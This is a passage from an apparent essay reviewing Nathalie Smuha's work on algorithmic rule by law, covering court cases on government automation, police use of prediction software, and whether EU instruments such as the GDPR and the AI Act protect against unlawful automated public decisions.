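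His expert witness, Anil Jain, explained that the accuracy of such software can depend on the images used to train it. Jain couldn't tell whether this product was biased, because he had no access to its training data, and he pointed out that the police couldn't tell either, for the same reason.

The High Court rejected the argument in 2019. It found "an air of unreality" in Bridges's complaint, since there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated and no suggestion that the police should have known of a problem when the trial began in 2017. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020. It thought Bridges had raised a serious issue that the police should have considered properly. It noted that Jain couldn't test the software because the manufacturer had refused to release the details, citing commercial confidentiality. It also found fundamental deficiencies in the legal framework for using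 the technology.

Smuha regards the High Court's reasoning as a blatant example of how missing information can obstruct judicial review, and she seems right. The court expected Bridges to provide evidence that he had no way of getting. It had some reason to ask what the police should have known in 2017, because it is unfair to blame an authority for overlooking a risk that nobody could have foreseen. But the police had a duty to consider the risk, and an authority that has never asked its supplier about bias can't use its ignorance as a defence for long.

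The Hague court and the Court of Appeal reached similar results on different legal grounds. In The Hague, the state had to justify interfering with private life, and it couldn't do so while refusing to disclose its model. In the British appeal, the argument about bias concerned whether the police had investigated if their system was biased. Neither court found that the system was biased, and a claimant who had to prove bias first would probably have lost both cases.

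### Two police forces

The remaining evidence is about how officials use a system's output. One of the Berlin police interviewed about KrimPro, the crime-prediction tool, said that following even a stupid prediction carried no personal risk, because "it will not be my responsibility".

The Dutch police used their own system more freely, and Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels attribute the difference to social norms. Smuha therefore accepts that software need not take away much of an official's freedom to judge, but she adds that it can reinforce obedience in organisations that already leave little room for criticism.

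The comparison covers two police forces with different systems, so it can't rule out that the software made some difference. But the contrast within the Netherlands supports the same conclusion. National culture can't easily explain why Dutch police officers treated predictions as advice while tax officials in the same country demanded back a year's allowance over missing paperwork. The tax authority faced political pressure to crack down on fraud and followed a reading of the law that left no room for small mistakes, and the courts let it carry on for years.

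## Does EU law guard against this, and what would Smuha change?

In the Dutch childcare scandal, the courts stepped in only after the harm was done. Smuha wants legal protection that starts earlier. At the end of her fourth chapter, Smuha lists what a legal system would need to prevent algorithmic rule by law:

1. Prior and continuous oversight: somebody checks a system before an authority uses it and keeps checking afterwards. This includes the "upstream" choices that developers make when they turn law into code.
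2. Public participation: citizens have a say in whether and how the state automates, within limits that protect minorities.
3. Private and public enforcement: individuals and public bodies can both enforce the rules, nationally and at EU level, so that protection doesn't depend only on the government at fault.
4. Stronger checks and balances: parliaments and courts can hold the executive to account, and interest groups can sue without having to show that a particular person suffered.
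5. Contestation and critical reflection: people can challenge decisions, and officials have room to disagree with the software.

She even suggests that the choice to automate a sensitive area is itself an administrative act, which courts should be able to review.

No single law could do all of this, and the EU designed several of the laws she examines for other purposes, so it makes more sense to judge them together. In the book's last chapter, *Conclusions* (2024), Smuha argues that together they don't meet her standard.

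### Tools against governments

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets member states suspend some of a country's rights, including its vote in the Council, for a serious and persistent breach of EU values. The Commission or a third of the member states can propose this, but every government except the accused one must agree that the breach exists, so a single ally can block it.

Smuha argues that automation could meet this high threshold, because one system can apply an unlawful reading of a statute to a whole population. But scale isn't enough by itself. Isolated breaches don't count because, as she accepts, a healthy democracy can normally correct them, as eventually happened in the childcare scandal. Article 7 is therefore a poor fit for careless automation, and it is slow against a deliberately illiberal government.

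The Conditionality Regulation allows the Commission and the Council to suspend EU funds when breaches of the rule of law harm the EU's budget or financial interests, as Baraggia and Bonelli (2022) explain in *Linking Money to Values*. Hungary and Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul it and lost in 2022. But a system that wrongly refuses residence permits may have no effect on the EU budget, however unlawful it is. Smuha suggests exploring a narrower use of the Regulation, to stop governments from spending EU money on software that damages the rule of law. That would at least address the contradiction she finds in EU policy, since the EU helps to pay for this infrastructure. The Commission has proposed writing rule-of-law conditions into the 2028–2034 budget, but this does little to weaken her criticism, because the proposal largely mirrors the existing tools, according to the Delors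 Centre's *Raising the cost of rule of law breaches*.

The Commission can also bring an infringement action, which means suing a member state in the Court of Justice for breaching EU law. Szabo (2025), in *EU Tools to Enforce the Rule of Law are Struggling*, points out that these actions can only target concrete concerns. The Commission therefore has to know what a system does before it can object. A citizen can't force it to sue.

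Citizens have a better chance through preliminary references, in which a national court asks the Court of Justice what EU law requires. The 2021 asylum ruling on casualty ratios began this way. So did a 2022 ruling on the screening of air passengers, in a case that a human rights organisation had brought before Belgium's constitutional court. The Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human intervention or review, and warned that their opacity could deprive people of an effective remedy.

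Smuha considers infringement actions and preliminary references more useful than the other two tools, but thinks they come too late. The passenger ruling complicates this, because it restricted systems that nobody had yet built. She accepts that a well-chosen lawsuit can prevent later harm of the same kind. But such a lawsuit requires someone to discover the problem and a national judge willing to refer it, which is less likely where the government controls the courts.

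The Commission also regularly monitors all 27 member states through its rule-of-law reports, according to Bonelli (2025). In her book, Smuha found that EU monitoring left out the risks of algorithmic regulation. In June 2026, she wrote that the threat was still not on lawmakers' agendas, but this general remark is only indirect evidence about the latest reports. Adding algorithmic regulation to the reports would be one of the easier changes she proposes, and governments would then have to answer questions about their systems.

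### Data protection

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals rights they can use themselves, including the right to correct their data and to object to its use for reasons specific to their situation. It applies to public authorities as well as companies, though criminal investigations fall under a separate directive. An authority needs a legal basis for processing personal data. If it relies on its public tasks, legislation must set out the purpose and be proportionate.

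Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to addressing Smuha's concerns. It protects people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Smuha (2025) describes this in *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* as a general prohibition with exceptions. One exception lets national law authorise such decisions if that law includes safeguards, so a government with a parliamentary majority can often get the permission it needs.

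Under official EU guidelines, an authority cannot get around the word "solely" by having an official approve whatever the software recommends, if the official has no real influence on the result. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case where a lender refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about the applicant. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

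The same reasoning should apply to the earlier hypothetical Belgian permit system. If officials nearly always followed its recommendations, the authority couldn't avoid Article 22 just because they signed the decisions. The ruling weakens Smuha's critique on this point, although a statute could still authorise the system.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. If the same rule applied to a public authority's supplier, citing "commercial confidentiality" would no longer settle the matter, as it did when Hackney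 refused to release its manuals.

Both rulings mainly help an individual contest a decision. They don't give the public a say in whether to automate, or require anyone to check in advance how a statute was translated into code. The GDPR also protects only natural persons, so it wouldn't help the Polish companies whose accounts the tax administration froze.

Enforcement is another weakness. Smuha notes that data protection authorities often lack the resources to do their work. Even a clear finding may not stop a breach. Some Dutch municipalities kept using their welfare-fraud spreadsheet after the ministry told them it breached the GDPR.

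In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. In practice, this would mainly make it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts. A public authority would still generally need legislation that authorises the decision and provides safeguards, so the proposal barely affects Smuha's argument about governments.

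### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. "High-risk" systems include those on a list covering eight areas, among them public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The list includes AI that helps authorities examine applications for residence permits, so it would cover the Belgian system.

Suppose a company builds the system for the Belgian authority. Under the Act's high-risk rules, the company must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check its data for quality and bias. It must document the system, build in automatic logging, design the system so that people can oversee it, and ensure adequate accuracy and security. The authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. A rejected applicant can complain to a supervisory authority,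 and can usually demand an explanation of the system's role if the decision seriously affected her.

Smuha welcomes these duties, which apply before anyone is harmed. The other EU laws mostly lack such early protection. The bans also restrict police, who may use live facial recognition in public places only with prior authorisation, and only to search for particular victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find people suspected or convicted of certain serious crimes. Scanning a peaceful Pride march to see who is there fits none of these purposes. But as Smuha and Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act*, a handbook chapter based partly on Smuha's book, the exceptions give states a reason to install the cameras, which a government could later misuse. The ban on live recognition also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage.

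### Why Smuha thinks it falls short

The EU based the Act mainly on its power to create a single market, and modelled it on product safety law for goods such as toys and lifts. For most of the listed high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no independent body has to check the result before the system is used. The provider also judges which remaining risks are acceptable. In the Belgian example, a software company would decide how much risk of wrongful refusals to accept, and the applicants would bear the consequences.

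Smuha and Yeung observe that most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems concern whether a system works reliably and as intended. None of them directly requires anyone to check whether the code's version of "exceptional circumstances" is a lawful reading of the statute. A system could have good data, complete logs and a stable error rate, and still misapply the law to every applicant. This is Smuha's strongest objection to the Act because, in her theory, the harm begins when law is translated into code.

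She also criticises the Act for giving public and private providers largely the same duties, although only the state can take away someone's right to stay in the country. The fundamental rights impact assessment partly addresses this, since it applies mainly to public bodies and to private ones that provide public services. Smuha and Yeung fear it will become a box-ticking exercise, because the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify it. They may be right, but this is a prediction, and even a questionnaire could have led South Wales Police to ask its supplier about bias before the facial recognition trial.

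The Act's definitions create a different gap. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes simpler traditional software. The Dutch spreadsheet would therefore probably fall outside it, as would much of the other rule-based software in Smuha's study. An authority could avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems by using simpler software.

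The list of high-risk uses also has limits. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas but can't add a new area. A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that its listed system poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which include many of the systems that worry Smuha.

The Act's duties are vague, so the Commission asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details in technical standards. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but those who do can be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Smuha and Yeung expect the standards to become binding in practice, even though the process of writing them is neither very open nor democratic. Engineers have no special authority to decide how many wrongful refusals a society should accept, even if they can agree on how to measure an error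 rate.

Smuha and Yeung cite a toy safety study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan to show that self-assessment is risky. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. But recalls also depend on how actively inspectors look for dangerous toys, and a broken toy is easier to recognise as defective than software that misapplies a statute. The study gives a reason to distrust self-assessment, but it can't show how badly self-assessment will work for government software.

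Smuha finds it ironic that the Act is supposed to protect people from rigid rule-following, yet its lists and standards may encourage it in the companies and authorities that have to comply.

### Could a member state be stricter?

Smuha also objects that the Act appears to set a maximum level of protection as well as a minimum. If the EU has fully harmonised the rules for AI systems, a country that wants to protect its citizens better may not be allowed to add its own requirements.

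One possible reply, drawn from her handbook chapter on public administrations, is that national constitutions and administrative law still bind an authority when it uses software. The authority must act lawfully, proportionately and impartially, and can't escape these duties by hiring a contractor. Many European countries also require a specific legal basis before an authority can hand certain tasks to an algorithmic system. In France, transparency has been the default for algorithms used in public decisions since 2016.

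These rules govern how the state treats people, while the AI Act mostly regulates systems that companies sell or organisations use. A Belgian law requiring an official to decide every residence application personally wouldn't stop anyone from selling permit software in Belgium. In its article on deployers (the organisations that use a system), the Act also provides that some of their main duties don't affect their other obligations under national law.

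But the Act expressly allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A company could argue that states have less freedom where the Act doesn't give such permission. So Smuha's worry is more convincing for national rules about how developers must build or test AI than for rules about how officials must make decisions. The Court of Justice will determine how much freedom states have.

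### A later start

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment delayed the duties for the listed high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their core content. Other high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products, have until August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028.

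In December 2026 the bans apply, but the company building the Belgian system has no high-risk duties yet. The amendments also simplify obligations for smaller organisations and extend the restrictions on harmful uses to sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Neither change addresses Smuha's objections. The delay strengthens her critique, since authorities can keep introducing systems before the main safeguards apply. It also means nobody can yet tell from experience whether those safeguards work.

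Other critics of the Act want less regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only bought time. This is partly compatible with Smuha's view, because a rule can be expensive to follow and still protect people poorly. Raposo and Smuha would still disagree about the solution, since Smuha wants more control over public authorities.

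### What she would change

Much of what Smuha recommends would not require new EU legislation. The Commission could bring more infringement actions, and governments could give data protection authorities more money and staff. Regulators and courts could interpret the AI Act broadly, for example by expecting authorities to consult the public during impact assessments. She also encourages people to go to court when a member state breaches its duties under the Act.

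Smuha wants judges to review whole systems, including the choices behind the code, instead of only the decision about one claimant. She also wants policymakers to explore public-interest lawsuits that don't depend on an injured individual. The SyRI case shows that such lawsuits can work, and other countries could, without waiting for the EU, copy the Dutch rules on who may sue.

Officials, legislators and judges would all need training. Smuha adds that training won't help officials much if they still have to meet targets that leave no time for thought, which fits the contrast between the Berlin and Dutch police. Her remedy may require more money for human decision-making, which governments are most likely to resist. Many automate to save money, and giving officials time to question the software will reduce the savings.

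She also asks for research on areas the book leaves out, such as AI in the courts, the power of private contractors, and the EU's own systems. When she finished the book, the EU was preparing ETIAS, which would automatically assess the risks posed by travellers who don't need a visa, so the EU would have to answer the same questions about its own software as about its members'.

Smuha offers directions for reform and says she isn't proposing detailed legal provisions, which is reasonable for a book about diagnosing a threat. She thinks governments may have to exclude software from some decisions altogether, because no safeguard will stop every misuse. But she leaves open the hardest choice, which is what decisions to exclude, and doesn't say how a legislature should identify them.
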